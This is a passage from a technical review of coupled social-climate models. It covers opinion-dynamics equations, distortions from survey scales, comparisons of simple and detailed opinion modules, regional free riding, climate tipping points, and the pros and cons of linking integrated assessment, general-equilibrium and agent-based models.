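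Experiments can do better because researchers control who meets whom. One design that Flache and colleagues describe varies the order of meetings. With simple assimilation, the order should hardly matter. With repulsion, people who first meet opponents should end up more polarised than people who first meet those they agree with. Researchers can also follow a whole school class or workplace over time, recording both friendships and opinions, to separate people who become similar to their friends from people who choose similar friends. Neither method covers a whole country, but the results could narrow the choice of equations before anyone fits them to national averages.

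Work on this problem has progressed since 2017. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe a surge in large-scale data on behaviour and devote a section to evidence from experiments, elections, surveys and social media. They caution that such data may measure opinion indirectly or with bias, and they still list connecting models more closely to data among the field's emerging frontiers.

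### Scales without units

A model with the right opinion equations can still give wrong predictions if the survey distorts the initial opinions. Agreement scales are ordinal, which means they rank people without measuring the distance between them. Nobody knows whether the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". Two questionnaires can therefore rank everyone identically and still produce very different numbers.

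*The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2023) showed how much this affects opinion models. One of its examples is the Deffuant model, in which two people with sufficiently similar opinions each move towards the other by the same amount, so the average opinion of the population never changes. Suppose one questionnaire records opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. A second questionnaire ranks everyone in the same order but records the square of each opinion, which gives an average of one third. The two forecasts of the average differ by 17% of the scale, although the people and the rule are the same.

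Carpentras and Quayle found larger differences with real data. They took five questions on trust in science from a survey of more than 140,000 people and built one scale from the first three questions and another from the last three. A score of 10 on the first scale corresponded to about 7 on the second. When they started the Deffuant model from each scale, the predicted averages for a country differed by up to 26%. Two other models gave maximum differences of 28% and 30%. For some countries, the Deffuant model predicted a positive public view of science on one scale and a negative view on the other.

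Part of this gap may arise because the two scales have only one question in common and so may measure somewhat different attitudes. But researchers who use survey data face the same uncertainty, because they rarely know how different survey questions would have changed their results.

Distortion also makes it harder to reject a bad model or recognise a good one. Carpentras and Quayle simulated a population that followed the Deffuant model exactly, then distorted its answers as a questionnaire might. The distorted data no longer looked like Deffuant output, so a researcher with only those data would have rejected the correct rule. One remedy they suggest is to estimate the distances between answers along with the other parameters. This would allow a model to use several surveys, but it adds unknowns to a problem that often has too many already.

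Cantone, in *I mildly disagree that our opinions should not be averaged*, argues that Carpentras and Quayle's assumptions do not hold in general and that researchers can often treat ordinal answers as numbers under weaker assumptions. Carpentras and Quayle answered a different critique in *Distorted claims about distortions* (2025), where they describe their central claim as a call for caution when putting survey answers into models. That modest claim is hard to dispute, but modellers still have to examine how large the distortions are in each survey.

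Moore and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by counting the people who give each answer instead of averaging scores. Their data still depend on where people draw the line between a major and a minor threat. In 2020, 69% of respondents called infectious diseases a major threat. If the pandemic changed what people regarded as "major", measured concern about climate change could have shifted even if nobody's view of the climate did.

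Pew's question has only three possible answers, which may matter too. *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (2021) reports that coarse scales have almost no effect on that model's predictions as long as they have at least four points. Random noise caused errors of up to 40%, and distortion caused errors of up to 80%. These figures might be quite different for Moore and colleagues' equations.

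Starnini and colleagues list opinion formats ranging from yes or no to continuous numbers, and note that modellers choose between them partly for convenience. Small details of the format can affect the answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the midpoint is 5.5, which nobody can choose, but many respondents may treat 5 as neutral. Behaviour is often easier to measure than opinion. The share of mitigators in Bury and colleagues' model corresponds at least roughly to things researchers can count, such as solar panels, although owners may install them for reasons unrelated to the climate.

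### Which futures can the data exclude?

Moore and colleagues say their parameters are only partly constrained. They argue that the range of possible futures can be wide and still have limits, and that many runs with imperfect parameters can reveal those limits. This defence is reasonable, because a modeller can rule out some combinations of parameters without knowing every value. For example, if people were easy to persuade, mixed freely with opponents and noticed every warm year, support for climate policy would have grown much faster than it did before 2020. The first hindcast gives such combinations little weight, whichever of the three assumptions is wrong.

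The data give weaker grounds for ruling out the futures that planners fear most. In 98% of the runs, warming by 2100 is more than half a degree below the 3.9 °C of the no-policy scenario, but this result depends heavily on the starting level of public support. Moore explained in the interview that the surveys already show fairly widespread support, so a run can end badly only if something prevents that support from becoming policy or prevents the policy from working. If many of the people who see climate change as a major threat would not accept a carbon price, the runs start with too much support.

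The choice of feedbacks probably makes the results more optimistic as well. Moore said that the team had tended to look for reinforcing feedbacks that speed up climate action. Livermore suggested one that slows it, in which climate damage weakens governments and international cooperation, leading to fewer emissions cuts and more damage. None of the 100,000 runs includes this feedback, but Moore thought it plausible and wanted to examine such cases in a later version.

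The runs are more dependable for deciding what to measure next. Moore pointed out that climate researchers can work on something else if changing a feedback's strength barely affects emissions. Status quo bias is a good candidate for more study because it helps distinguish the groups with long policy delays from the rest, and eight years of average carbon prices provided only weak evidence about it. Comparing how individual governments responded to changes in their own voters' opinions would probably reveal more than extending the nine-country average by a few years.

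## How much detail about people the projected warming depends on

Surveys may not show which opinion equations are right, but the choice between them might matter little for the projected warming. If an elaborate opinion module and a simple one lead to nearly the same temperature, modellers can safely use the simple one. Five papers from 2025 help to show whether they do. Four add detail about people, such as more levels of opinion or separate world regions. The fifth adds a tipping point in the climate, which makes the timing of people's response more important. Only one of the five directly compares a simple version with a detailed one, so the others give weaker evidence.

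### Two opinions or a hundred

*When Simple is Enough*, by Yazdan Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Madhur Anand and Chris Bauch, directly compares a simple and a detailed version of a social model. In the simple version, people either mitigate fully or not at all, while in the detailed version they can choose any of 100 levels of effort. The researchers joined each version to the same model of the carbon cycle and global temperature, switched on the social part in 2017 and ran the simulations to 2200.

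They did this with two different opinion modules. The first extends the imitation equation of Bury and colleagues to any number of levels. If xᵢ is the share of people at level i and sᵢ is their effort, from 0 to 1, the equations amount to:

yearly change in xᵢ = κ × xᵢ × (payoff of level i − average payoff)

payoff of level i = sᵢ × [b × f(T) − a] + δ × xᵢ

Here, a is the cost of full mitigation, b × f(T) is the perceived cost of warming, and δ is again the strength of social norms. Emissions fall in proportion to average effort.

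The researchers varied the learning rate, the cost of mitigation, the perceived cost of warming and the strength of norms, one at a time, with ten values for each. They measured the difference between the versions as follows:

error = total gap between the two temperature curves, 2017–2200 ÷ total warming over the same years

The error stayed below 15% in nearly all cases, and so did the equivalent error for average mitigation.

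This agreement comes partly from how the payoffs are defined. Apart from norms, the payoff is proportional to effort, so the best choice is full effort when the bracket is positive and none when it is negative. The detailed version therefore tends towards the same two extremes as the simple one.

A different cost curve could give a different result. Suppose the cost is a × s², so that each further cut costs more than the last, and that a and b × f(T) both equal 1. The payoff without norms is then s − s², which is highest at half effort. With 100 levels of effort, people would settle near the middle and emissions would halve. With only two levels, people would be indifferent between full effort and none, and a slight change in cost could move everybody to one or the other. Real costs probably look more like this curve, since it is easier to turn down a thermostat than to give up a car.

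Even with proportional payoffs, the detailed version can change more slowly. Without norms, average effort rises at a rate proportional to the variance of effort in the population. If half the people mitigate fully and half do nothing, the variance is 0.25. If people are spread evenly over the 100 levels, it is about 0.08, so the average rises a third as fast.

A 15% error is not always small. If warming averaged 3 °C over the period, the average gap between the two versions would be 0.45 °C, nearly as much as the difference between the two Paris targets. About 1 °C of that warming took place before 2017 and is the same in both versions, so the gap is more than a fifth of the warming that people could still affect. A total also doesn't show when the gap occurs. An average gap of 0.3 °C could mean 0.3 °C throughout, or 0.9 °C for 61 years and none for the other 122.

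### Opinions with an anchor

The second opinion module is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed in the 1990s. People in this model are influenced by others but never entirely let go of their own private view. An opinion X runs from −1 (no mitigation) to +1 (full mitigation) and changes as follows:

change in Xᵢ = Ψ × [λᵢ × (Σ wᵢⱼ × (Xⱼ − Xᵢ) + R) + (1 − λᵢ) × (private view − Xᵢ)]

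Susceptibility, λ, determines how much a person responds to outside influence relative to the private view, and Ψ sets the overall speed. The weight wᵢⱼ shrinks as two people's opinions move apart. With the baseline settings, it is 37% of its maximum at a gap of 0.35 and about 2% at a gap of 1.4.

R is the pressure from the climate. It is about −0.8 in a cool world, where it pushes people away from mitigation, and rises to about +0.6 once warming is well past a threshold of 2 or 3 °C. The baseline values draw on a network model in *From Opinion Polarization to Climate Action* (Satheesh Kumar, Josić and colleagues, 2025).

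In the simple version in this test, people still hold and exchange graded opinions, and the computer rounds each one to −1 or +1 only to calculate emissions, so it is not really a model with two opinions. Suppose that 60% of people are at +0.2 and 40% are at −0.2. The average is 0.04 without rounding, which gives emissions of 48% of the baseline, and 0.2 with rounding, which gives 40%. If everyone is at +0.2, emissions are 40% without rounding and zero with it.

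The error was below 10% in nearly all cases. The exception was a population with very high average susceptibility. A simplified calculation suggests why. If everyone is equally susceptible, the influences between pairs of people cancel out, and the average opinion settles at:

average private view + R × λ / (1 − λ)

The climate shifts the average opinion by R when λ is 0.5 and by 4R when λ is 0.8, up to the limits of the scale. Highly susceptible people also give little weight to their differing private views, so their opinions bunch together. If those opinions all cross zero at about the same time, rounding turns a gradual cut in emissions into a sudden one.

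The researchers repeated both comparisons with a model of forest and grassland in place of the climate. The simple version again did well, except that the two versions disagreed more in the Friedkin–Johnsen runs when the forest turned back into grassland extremely slowly. Rounding alone doesn't explain the errors in those runs, because the versions also started from different opinions, with everyone at zero in one and half the people at each extreme in the other.

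In the Friedkin–Johnsen runs with the forest model, the simple and detailed versions also differed more in average opinion than in forest cover. A model can therefore be accurate enough for studying forest cover but too crude for studying opinion. The researchers recommend the simple version as a practical substitute in moderate conditions and the detailed one near critical transitions. They did not test whether the two versions agree on extreme outcomes or short-lived swings.

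### Five regions that share one atmosphere

Punnavajhala and colleagues kept the two behaviours and the imitation equation but gave each of five world regions its own population. People learn only from others in their region. The regions affect one another through the temperature, which depends on the emissions of all five.

For each region, projected energy costs set the cost of mitigation, and estimates of lost income set the harm from warming. The starting support and the strength of norms came from a survey of 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. It asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and each person who would only give less counted as half a supporter.

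| Region | Starting support in the survey | Strength of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 76% | 0.66 |
| Latin America | 73% | 0.67 |
| Middle East and Africa | 72% | 0.60 |
| OECD | 60% | 0.58 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 54% | 0.56 |

The survey influences the results less than the table suggests. Punnavajhala and colleagues multiplied the starting support by a scaling factor. They fitted this factor, the learning rate, and the relative weights of norms and climate damage to make emissions follow a published pathway. The baseline run follows RCP4.5, so its overall warming is largely an input. In that run, Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and Africa don't reach majority support until soon after 2030, although more than 70% of survey respondents there supported action. The fitted factor must have reduced their starting support to below half.

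The measure of norms is also doubtful. It averages people's answers to two questions about support for climate action: whether their compatriots should fight global warming, and how many they think would pay to do so. In the equation, however, strong norms push people towards whichever behaviour is more common, so a region that strongly approves of climate action can end up with strong pressure against it if most people there don't act.

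Regions differ widely. In the baseline run, the OECD reaches majority support in about 2060, but support in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union falls almost to zero by 2090. Regions also respond to one another. With stronger norms in the OECD, support there in 2100 falls by nearly 100%. The world gets hotter as a result, and support in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union rises by almost 200%, from a very low level. When weak norms keep the OECD's support close to the baseline, support in the other region can drop by about 75% because it benefits from the OECD's efforts without making its own.

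This free riding leads to a result that contradicts the earlier advice to speed up social learning. With strong norms in every region, the peak temperature was lowest at a moderate learning rate:

| Learning rate | Peak warming |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 2.8 °C |
| 0.1 | 2.5 °C |
| 0.3 | almost 3.1 °C |

At the highest rate, support in Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and Africa recovers before 2030 and slows the warming. People in the OECD then feel less need to act, and they respond only after 2080. Bury and colleagues modelled a single population, in which faster learning lowered the peak because nobody could leave the work to another region. The reversal occurs only for some strengths of norms, but it shows that dividing the world into regions can change which policy looks best.

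Punnavajhala and colleagues compared different settings of the five-region model but did not compare it with a one-region model. A hypothetical example shows when dividing people into regions would matter. It has two equally large regions where the cost of mitigating and the concern about warming cancel out, so only norms affect whether people mitigate. If 80% of people mitigate in one region and 20% in the other, the first moves towards 100% and the second towards zero. The average stays at 50%, as it would in a single mixed population, so emissions are the same with or without the division. If the shares are 80% and 40%, the regions still move towards 100% and zero, and the average falls from 60% to 50%. A mixed population would start with a 60% majority and move towards full mitigation. Regional detail changes who mitigates in both cases, but it changes the temperature only in the second.

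Adding the missing links between regions could also change the results. Films, news and migrants carry opinions across borders, and people in an OECD country who saw Asia switch to solar power might want to do the same. The model includes only the opposite reaction, in which success elsewhere makes people complacent.

### Rich and poor, with a forest as the outcome

The forest model of Wisniewski and colleagues has no emissions, so it cannot be used to test whether the division between rich and poor affects global warming. The local temperature rises by up to 5 °C if the forest disappears. People in the model judge the danger by how much forest has vanished in ten years, and a loss of 20 percentage points counts as 1.5 °C of warming.

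Each additional person who mitigates adds less forest cover than the one before. At the ideal temperature for growth, the equations give a final forest cover of 50% if nobody mitigates, 75% if half the population does and 83% if everyone does. Near the top of this range, societies with quite different shares of people mitigating could therefore have almost the same forest cover.

Wisniewski and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and they describe it as a proof of concept. The only estimate of how homophily and inequality affect global temperature is still the 0.7 °C that Menard and colleagues found with closely related social equations.

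### A minority that grows after disasters

*Tipping to Climate Action* replaces imitation with a social model from a 2018 study by Damon Centola and colleagues of how a committed minority can overturn a social convention. Most people in the model remember the last 25 opinions they heard and repeat whichever was more common. The committed minority speaks in favour of climate action whatever it hears. If this minority exceeds about 31% of the population, everyone eventually comes to favour climate action, and the change is permanent. Otherwise, most people continue to favour inaction.

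The minority starts at 10%. Every extreme weather event adds 1.4 percentage points, which then gradually fade. Emissions depend on r, the share of conversations in which people speak for climate action:

emissions = r × lowest pathway + (1 − r) × highest pathway

Judging by the published values, warming alone rarely causes the change. If the fading rate is per day, like the model's time step, an event loses half its effect in just under a year. The formula for extreme events gives about 4.5 a year at 1.2 °C of warming and 6.4 a year at 4.9 °C. On average, the minority would then grow from about 19% to 22% of the population, well short of the 31% threshold. Crossing it takes an unlucky run of disasters close together, which becomes somewhat more likely as the planet warms.

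About 40% of the 10,000 simulations crossed the threshold, mostly late in the century. In the rest, median warming was 4.9 °C in 2100. When society changed around 2030, emissions followed the lowest pathway from then on, which by itself gives about 2.3 °C in the same climate model. A change around 2090 made little difference to the temperature in 2100, even though emissions fell at once from about 100 Gt of carbon dioxide a year to below zero.

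The 40% does not indicate how likely such a change is, because the researchers chose parameters that would make it happen in roughly half the runs. They present all the results as qualitative. They also suggest that a second committed minority, of people who deny climate change, might make the change reversible.

The model assumes that opinions change much faster than the climate, so society always settles immediately. In the imitation model of Bury and colleagues, people can take decades to copy a better option. Both models can produce dangerous delays. Faster conversation would help the slow imitators, but in the first model it would achieve nothing until the minority was large enough.

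### When a small difference crosses a threshold

Small errors in the social part could become large if the climate has a tipping point. In *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch used the original imitation equation and added a natural release of carbon, from burning forests for example, that begins when warming passes 2 or 3 °C. Mitigation cannot reduce this release directly. They varied its maximum from zero to 5 Gt of carbon a year. The top of that range equals about 18 Gt of carbon dioxide, nearly half of what the world emits today.

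The researchers ran the model with and without this release. In the worst cases, the two temperature curves separated around 2060 with the lower threshold and around 2120 with the higher one. With other combinations of learning rate and release size, they separated up to about 120 years later with the lower threshold and up to about 60 years later with the higher one, or not at all.

For a given size of release, the extra warming was greatest when people learned at an intermediate rate. Fast learners stop emitting before the threshold for the release is reached, while very slow learners probably emit so much that the natural release adds relatively little. At intermediate rates, a modest difference in how quickly people change can determine whether the release happens.

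The climate model in *When Simple is Enough* has no such release. Suppose warming peaks at 1.95 °C with 100 levels of opinion and at 2.05 °C with two. The gap is only 5%, but with a threshold at 2 °C it could determine whether the forests burn. The finding that two opinions are usually enough therefore applies to a climate that responds smoothly.

*Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* also includes a sensitivity test that changes every parameter by 5%, regardless of how uncertain each one is. People seem to hardly matter in this test, because sunlight, the initial temperature, the planet's reflectivity and humidity have the largest effects. But 5% more sunlight would add about 13 watts per square metre of absorbed heat, more than all the extra heating in RCP8.5, and sunlight is known more precisely than that. The social learning rate, by contrast, could plausibly be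 several times higher or lower than the baseline. A useful test would vary each parameter over the range in which its true value might lie.

### What an average temperature can hide

| Paper | Detail added | Overall outcome | Who mitigates, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Simple is Enough* | 100 levels of opinion | Temperature error mostly below 15% | Average mitigation also similar in most runs |
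| Punnavajhala and colleagues | Five regions | Peak of 2.5 to 3.1 °C, depending on the learning rate | Some regions act decades later than others |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Rich and poor groups | Forest cover changes in either direction; global warming not measured | Homophily can leave the poor to act alone |
| *Tipping to Climate Action* | Committed minority | Much cooler if society changes early, similar if late | Chance clusters of disasters set the date |
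| *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* | Natural release of carbon | Much hotter if the release begins | With very strong norms, the release can trigger mass mitigation |

The number of opinion levels seems to matter least for global temperature, at least with these payoffs. Details matter more if they change when most people start to mitigate, or if they let one part of the world wait for another.

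Global temperature depends mainly on total emissions over many years. A society in which everyone cuts emissions by half therefore warms the planet as much as one in which half the people cut them to zero and the rest do nothing. But the second society is deeply divided, and a proposal to ban petrol cars would go very differently there. If a simple model and a detailed one agree on the temperature, this shows only that temperature is insensitive to the added detail. The detail may still be needed to predict votes, conflict or the chance that a policy survives.

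The choice of output matters just as much outside climate research, for example when a modeller decides whether to model dependence on AI as an average or simulate individuals. Two societies may delegate the same average share of decisions to AI even if, in one of them, a small group keeps control and everyone else has none.

More detail in a model doesn't guarantee more varied behaviour either. *Simple or complicated agent-based models?* distinguishes how complicated a model's structure is from how complex its behaviour is, and describes the relationship between the two as non-linear. For example, the 100-level version has 98 more groups than the simple version but mostly moves towards the same two extremes. Dividing a population in two adds much less detail, yet in the forest model it can determine whether the forest survives.

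### One family of equations

The five papers are not independent evidence. Punnavajhala and colleagues and *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* use the imitation equation of Bury and colleagues almost unchanged. Wisniewski and colleagues took their version from Menard and colleagues, who had adapted the same equation. Half of *When Simple is Enough* extends the equation to more levels. Only the committed minority and the Friedkin–Johnsen model have a different origin.

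The climate parts overlap as well. Three of the papers use versions of a carbon-cycle model that Timothy Lenton published in 2000, and Lenton helped write the study of five regions. Bauch and Anand co-authored those three papers, as well as the 2019 and 2021 models. Reusing equations makes the results easier to compare, but any mistake in the shared equations will probably appear in every paper that uses them.

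One example is the repeated finding that the social learning rate, κ, matters a great deal. This rate multiplies everything else in the imitation equation, so a second paper that uses the same equation and finds a strong effect of κ mostly confirms that the equation works as written. Another example is that all three papers with the shared climate model assume that people who mitigate fully emit nothing.

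Agreement between models from different families is more informative. In both the imitation models and the committed-minority model, a society that changes late ends up much hotter than one that changes early. This result follows from how long carbon dioxide stays in the air, so it doesn't depend on how people form opinions. The models agree much less about what would make people change sooner.

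## Linking large existing models, and the case against doing so

Nearly all the coupled models described so far are small, and in most cases one team wrote the climate and social equations to work together. Governments and central banks rely on much larger models of energy and the economy, which took decades to build. Researchers can add people's behaviour to one of these by linking it to a second model, leaving the original mostly unchanged.

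Filatova, Akkerman and colleagues (2025), in *The power of bridging decision scales*, argue for such links between IAMs, ABMs and computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. CGE models calculate the prices at which supply meets demand in many markets at once.

| Kind of model | Whose decisions it contains | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | Imaginary planners for the world or large regions | Long-term paths of energy use, emissions and temperature | Little room for differences between people, or for politics |
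| CGE | Typical firms, households and governments that respond to prices | How a shock spreads between industries and regions | Simplified behaviour |
| ABM | Many different people, firms or banks that follow rules and interact | Social influence, learning, and who gains or loses | Needs so much computing and local data that it rarely covers more than one country |

### One-way and two-way links

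Filatova and colleagues describe three links that researchers have already built.

| Question | First model to second | Second model back to first | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could climate policy cause a financial crisis? | IAM to ABM: carbon price and energy scenario | Nothing | One-way |
| How does households' protection against climate damage affect the economy? | CGE to ABM: economic conditions that limit what households can do | Consumption, spending on protection, and damage suffered | Every year |
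| Will voters let governments promise net-zero emissions? | ABM to IAM: voters' perception of climate risk and their financial limits, which influence 57 regional governments in climate talks | The resulting agreements, which change emissions | Every five years |

The last of these comes closest to adding an opinion module to a macro model. It gives each of its 57 governments its own voters, whereas Moore and colleagues' model used one carbon price to represent all the OECD countries.

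Modellers have to choose how often the two models exchange results. If the models do so every five years, a public backlash that begins in 2031 and dies down by 2034 may have no effect on the talks in 2035. Conversely, an IAM may give a carbon price only for 2030 and 2035 when a model of bank lending needs one for every quarter. Drawing a straight line between the two prices, the obvious way to fill the gap, removes the sudden jumps that cause trouble for banks.

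With a two-way link, the results of the two models also have to agree. A time lag makes this easy, because the economy in 2031 can respond to public opinion in 2030. Without a lag, the modeller runs the models in turn until the results converge, meaning they stop changing. In the invented example near the start of this report, final warming W equals 4 − 0.25W. A first guess of 4 °C gives 3, 3.25, 3.19 and 3.20 °C in successive rounds, close to the exact answer of 3.2 °C.

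The procedure can fail even when an answer exists. If people respond five times as strongly, W = 4 − 1.25W and the answer is about 1.8 °C, but successive rounds give −1, 5.25 and −2.6 °C, and the swings keep growing. A common remedy is to move only part of the way towards each new value. Moving halfway gives 1.5, 1.81 and 1.77 °C, and the values soon settle. If the system has a tipping point, there may be two consistent answers, and the starting guess can determine which one the modeller finds.

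Many IAMs are also hard to link to an ABM because they optimise the actions for every year at once. The planner's best choice for 2030 depends on what voters will accept in 2060, but an ABM that runs year by year has not simulated 2060 yet. The modeller has to run both models over the whole period repeatedly or settle for a one-way link.

### One link, variable by variable

*Safeguarding macro-financial stability under carbon pricing and rapid energy transition* (Fierro, Reissl and colleagues) used a one-way link to study the financial question in the first row of the table above. Its IAM, WITCH, divides the world into 17 regions. A planner in each region maximises that region's own welfare, given what the others do. Its ABM, DSK, simulates firms, banks, households, a government and a central bank, and can produce recessions and bankruptcies. DSK contains only one economy, so the researchers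 combined the 17 regions into a single world economy. They used the WITCH scenarios only up to 2050, although these run to 2100.

DSK and WITCH both already had an energy sector. The researchers replaced part of DSK's with eight energy producers, each using a different technology, such as coal, wind or nuclear power. WITCH provides the producers' technology and costs, and DSK determines how much energy the economy buys.

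| Quantity in the linked model | What the researchers calculate it from |
|---|---|
| Energy price and carbon tax | The values in WITCH, adjusted for inflation in DSK |
| Energy produced by each technology | Energy mix in WITCH and total energy demand in DSK |
| Firms' energy bills | Energy demand in DSK and the adjusted energy price |
| New capacity | Energy production and a target of 90% for the share of capacity in use |
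| Investment | New capacity and the cost of building it |
| Running and maintenance costs | Production, capacity and the unit costs in WITCH |
| Emissions | Production and the emissions per unit of energy in WITCH |
| Carbon tax payments | Emissions and the adjusted carbon tax |
| Demand for credit | The producer's costs, investment and tax payments, the loans it must refinance, and its bank deposits |

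Suppose the economy in DSK needs 1,000 units of energy and coal provides 20% of energy in WITCH. The coal producer supplies 200 units. If each unit emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and the tax is $50 a tonne, the producer owes $10,000. If prices in DSK have risen by 10%, the tax rises to $55 a tonne and the producer owes $11,000. If the producer's deposits don't cover its costs, it has to borrow, and if it can't repay the loan, it defaults.

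The researchers compared current policies with two scenarios in which a carbon tax, introduced in 2025, limits warming to 2 °C or 1.5 °C. In both, energy prices rose sharply at first, and the economy went through a period of high unemployment and inflation. Wages fell as a share of income. The coal sector defaulted on about 10% of its debt in the 2 °C scenario and 20% in the 1.5 °C scenario, while oil and gas were hardly affected. Returning the tax revenue to households reduced unemployment most in the 2020s, when the tax raised a lot of money. Lower interest rates helped more in the 2030s.

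WITCH could not have produced these results by itself. According to Fierro and colleagues, none of the 1,100 scenarios in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report includes unemployment, inflation or the state of the banks.

However, the two models don't fit together perfectly. WITCH sometimes requires more energy from a technology than its producer in DSK can supply. The mismatches were small, so the researchers let producers exceed 100% of capacity. More strangely, the economy booms before 2020 in both scenarios with a new tax. This happens because investors in WITCH foresee the tax and start building early, and the extra spending stimulates the economy in DSK. Real investors in the 2010s could not be sure that a global carbon tax would arrive in 2025.

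The one-way link also means that a recession in DSK cannot change the carbon tax. If a recession reduced energy use by 5%, emissions would be 5% lower than planned in WITCH, and a lower tax would meet the target. Voters cannot change the tax either, because Fierro and colleagues assume for simplicity that all countries comply, even when unemployment is high. They see a two-way link, in which the tax would respond to the simulated economy, as a natural next step.

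### Extend, link or rebuild

Filatova and colleagues compare linking with two alternatives. Adding a feature to an existing model is quicker, but the feature has to be simple and the model's old weaknesses remain. Building a new model from scratch lets the modeller choose every assumption, but it takes a lot of time and money, and policymakers have no reason to trust the result at first. Filatova and colleagues count World3 among the early attempts to build such a "supermodel".

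They recommend linking models when a question involves decisions at several levels, such as households and national governments, and the better answer justifies the extra work. Each model should contribute what the other lacks, and researchers should design the link for a particular question. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement because nobody knows in advance how much better the answer will be. The article also lists better predictions among the benefits of linking, but it reports no new data. Its examples mainly show that linked models can answer more questions, whereas a forecast of unemployment, for example, is useful only if it is reasonably accurate.

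Extending an existing model can be enough to bring in voters. *Integrating public opinion and political dynamics into (agent-based) integrated assessment* (Di Benedetto, Lackner et al., 2026) adds public opinion and elections to DSK itself. Every four model years, households choose between a green party and a brown one. Climate policy can lose votes by hurting the economy, but it can also strengthen green industries, which then promote awareness of climate change. Early results suggest that a carbon tax alone is vulnerable to backlash and lobbying. Packages that also ban new fossil-fuel plants seem to survive more often.

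A fourth option is a framework that lets researchers write separate parts to fit together from the start. In 2020, Jonathan Donges, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues published copan:CORE, open-source software in which modellers assign each process to one of three groups: the environment, the "metabolism" of society (its economy and use of resources), or culture. Processes can belong to individuals, areas of land, whole societies or the world. They can also follow different kinds of rule, so that a forest grows continuously, an election takes place every four years, and people change their minds at random moments. The software runs all of these on one clock, and shared definitions of variables help prevent errors such as one part using tonnes of carbon and another tonnes of carbon dioxide.

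The 2020 paper illustrates the framework with a model of a small invented world, which the researchers ran with and without environmental awareness, social learning and voting. This design avoids many problems with units and time steps. But modellers would have to rewrite much of an existing model such as WITCH to use it this way, and no software can check whether two parts make contradictory assumptions about people.

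### Models that fit together only as software

Alexey Voinov and Herman Shugart named this last problem in 2013. They called a combination of models an "integronster" if it works perfectly well as software but is ugly or even useless as a model. For example, an opinion module that needs people's income may be given output per head from a macro model. Both are in dollars per year, so the program runs without an error. But output per head can rise while most people's wages fall, as might happen if machines replaced workers. The simulated voters would then be content when they should be angry.

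In meeting slides, Voinov (2014) pointed out that different teams build the parts of a linked model for different purposes and with different assumptions, and asked whether these are compatible. The early boom in Fierro and colleagues' model is a mild case of this problem, because it comes from combining farsighted investors with an economy that keeps falling out of balance.

Supporters of linking largely accept the criticism. Filatova and colleagues use the same word, list conceptual alignment first among five challenges, and write that the fundamental difficulties are mainly conceptual. They think researchers can overcome them if they work closely together and don't treat each other's models as black boxes.

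Voinov and Shugart also suggested a remedy: putting data between the models. Suppose surveys show that 50% of people support a policy, but the opinion module gives 62%. After unemployment rises, the module gives 59%. The modeller subtracts only this three-point fall from the survey figure, so the macro model uses 47%. This keeps the module's 12-point error out of the macro model. The remedy works less well if the module contains a tipping point, because people may react very differently to bad news when support is 62% than when it is 50%.

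Linked models become harder to calibrate as they become more complicated. Voinov and Shugart therefore saw more promise in what they called integral modelling, in which researchers model the whole system together and simplify it as they go. The small coupled models of 2018 to 2022 mostly took this approach.

### Counting the same behaviour twice

A macro model without an opinion module may still contain the effects of opinion. If researchers fit it to historical data, its parameters reflect everything that influenced those data, including public concern about the climate. Adding an opinion module then counts that concern twice.

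Suppose that emissions per dollar of output have fallen by 2% a year, and that public concern caused a quarter of this fall through stricter laws and greener purchases. A macro model that continues the trend already includes this effect. If a modeller adds an opinion module that lowers emissions per dollar by another 0.5% a year, the linked model counts this effect twice, and the annual fall becomes 2.5%. After 50 years, emissions per dollar are 28% of their starting value instead of 36%, so the linked model underestimates emissions by more than a fifth, even though each part is correct on its own. The same could happen with a model of AI adoption if researchers fitted it to years in which public distrust was already slowing companies down.

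The remedy is to remove the effect from one of the two parts. In this example, the modeller would lower the macro model's trend to 1.5% before adding the opinion module. Similarly, Fierro and colleagues replaced part of the energy sector in DSK instead of running two energy sectors side by side. Moore and colleagues reduced the risk by starting from a scenario without climate policy.

Energy sectors are easier to separate than attitudes, because modellers can see which equations describe power stations. A typical IAM has no separate equation for public concern, and its contribution to past trends is hard to measure for the same reasons that the opinion equations were hard to fit to data. A modeller can at least check whether the macro model already includes the effect of public concern by running the linked model over past years with the opinion module switched off. If the macro model still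 reproduces the whole historical trend, it probably includes the effect already.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

Errors can build up along a chain of models. If three models each overestimate by 10% and their errors multiply, the final figure is about 33% too high (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33).

In a two-way link, an error can also come back to where it started. Suppose that an error of 1 returns as an error of g after one trip around the loop. When g is between −1 and 1, the total error is:

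1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

A reinforcing feedback doubles the error when g is 0.5 and makes it five times as large when g is 0.8. With a dampening feedback, g is negative and the error shrinks. In the first warming example, g is −0.25, so an error of 1 °C in the starting figure of 4 °C changes the final warming by only 0.8 °C. Linking two models therefore does not always make their errors worse, and the risk is greatest when reinforcing feedbacks are strong.

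Researchers can test how much errors matter by running a model many times with different parameters, but this is harder with large models. Moore and colleagues ran their small model 100,000 times. Fierro and colleagues averaged 300 runs for each scenario, so testing 1,000 combinations of parameters in the same way would take 300,000 runs per scenario. Voinov lists the spread of errors alongside the "complexity curse". Filatova and colleagues use the same phrase to argue against supermodels, in which too many interacting mechanisms make the results hard to understand. A linked model with as many mechanisms would have the same problem.

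### Pindyck's objection

Some critics think the large models are a poor foundation for this kind of work. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in a 2013 article that we can learn very little about climate policy from IAMs. He said that modellers can get almost any result they like by choosing the discount rate, which sets how much the welfare of future generations counts. He also argued that the curves linking temperature to economic damage have no basis in theory or data, and that the models give a false impression of precision. His criticism covered DICE, the model built by Nordhaus, who had made a similar complaint about World3's predecessor forty years earlier.

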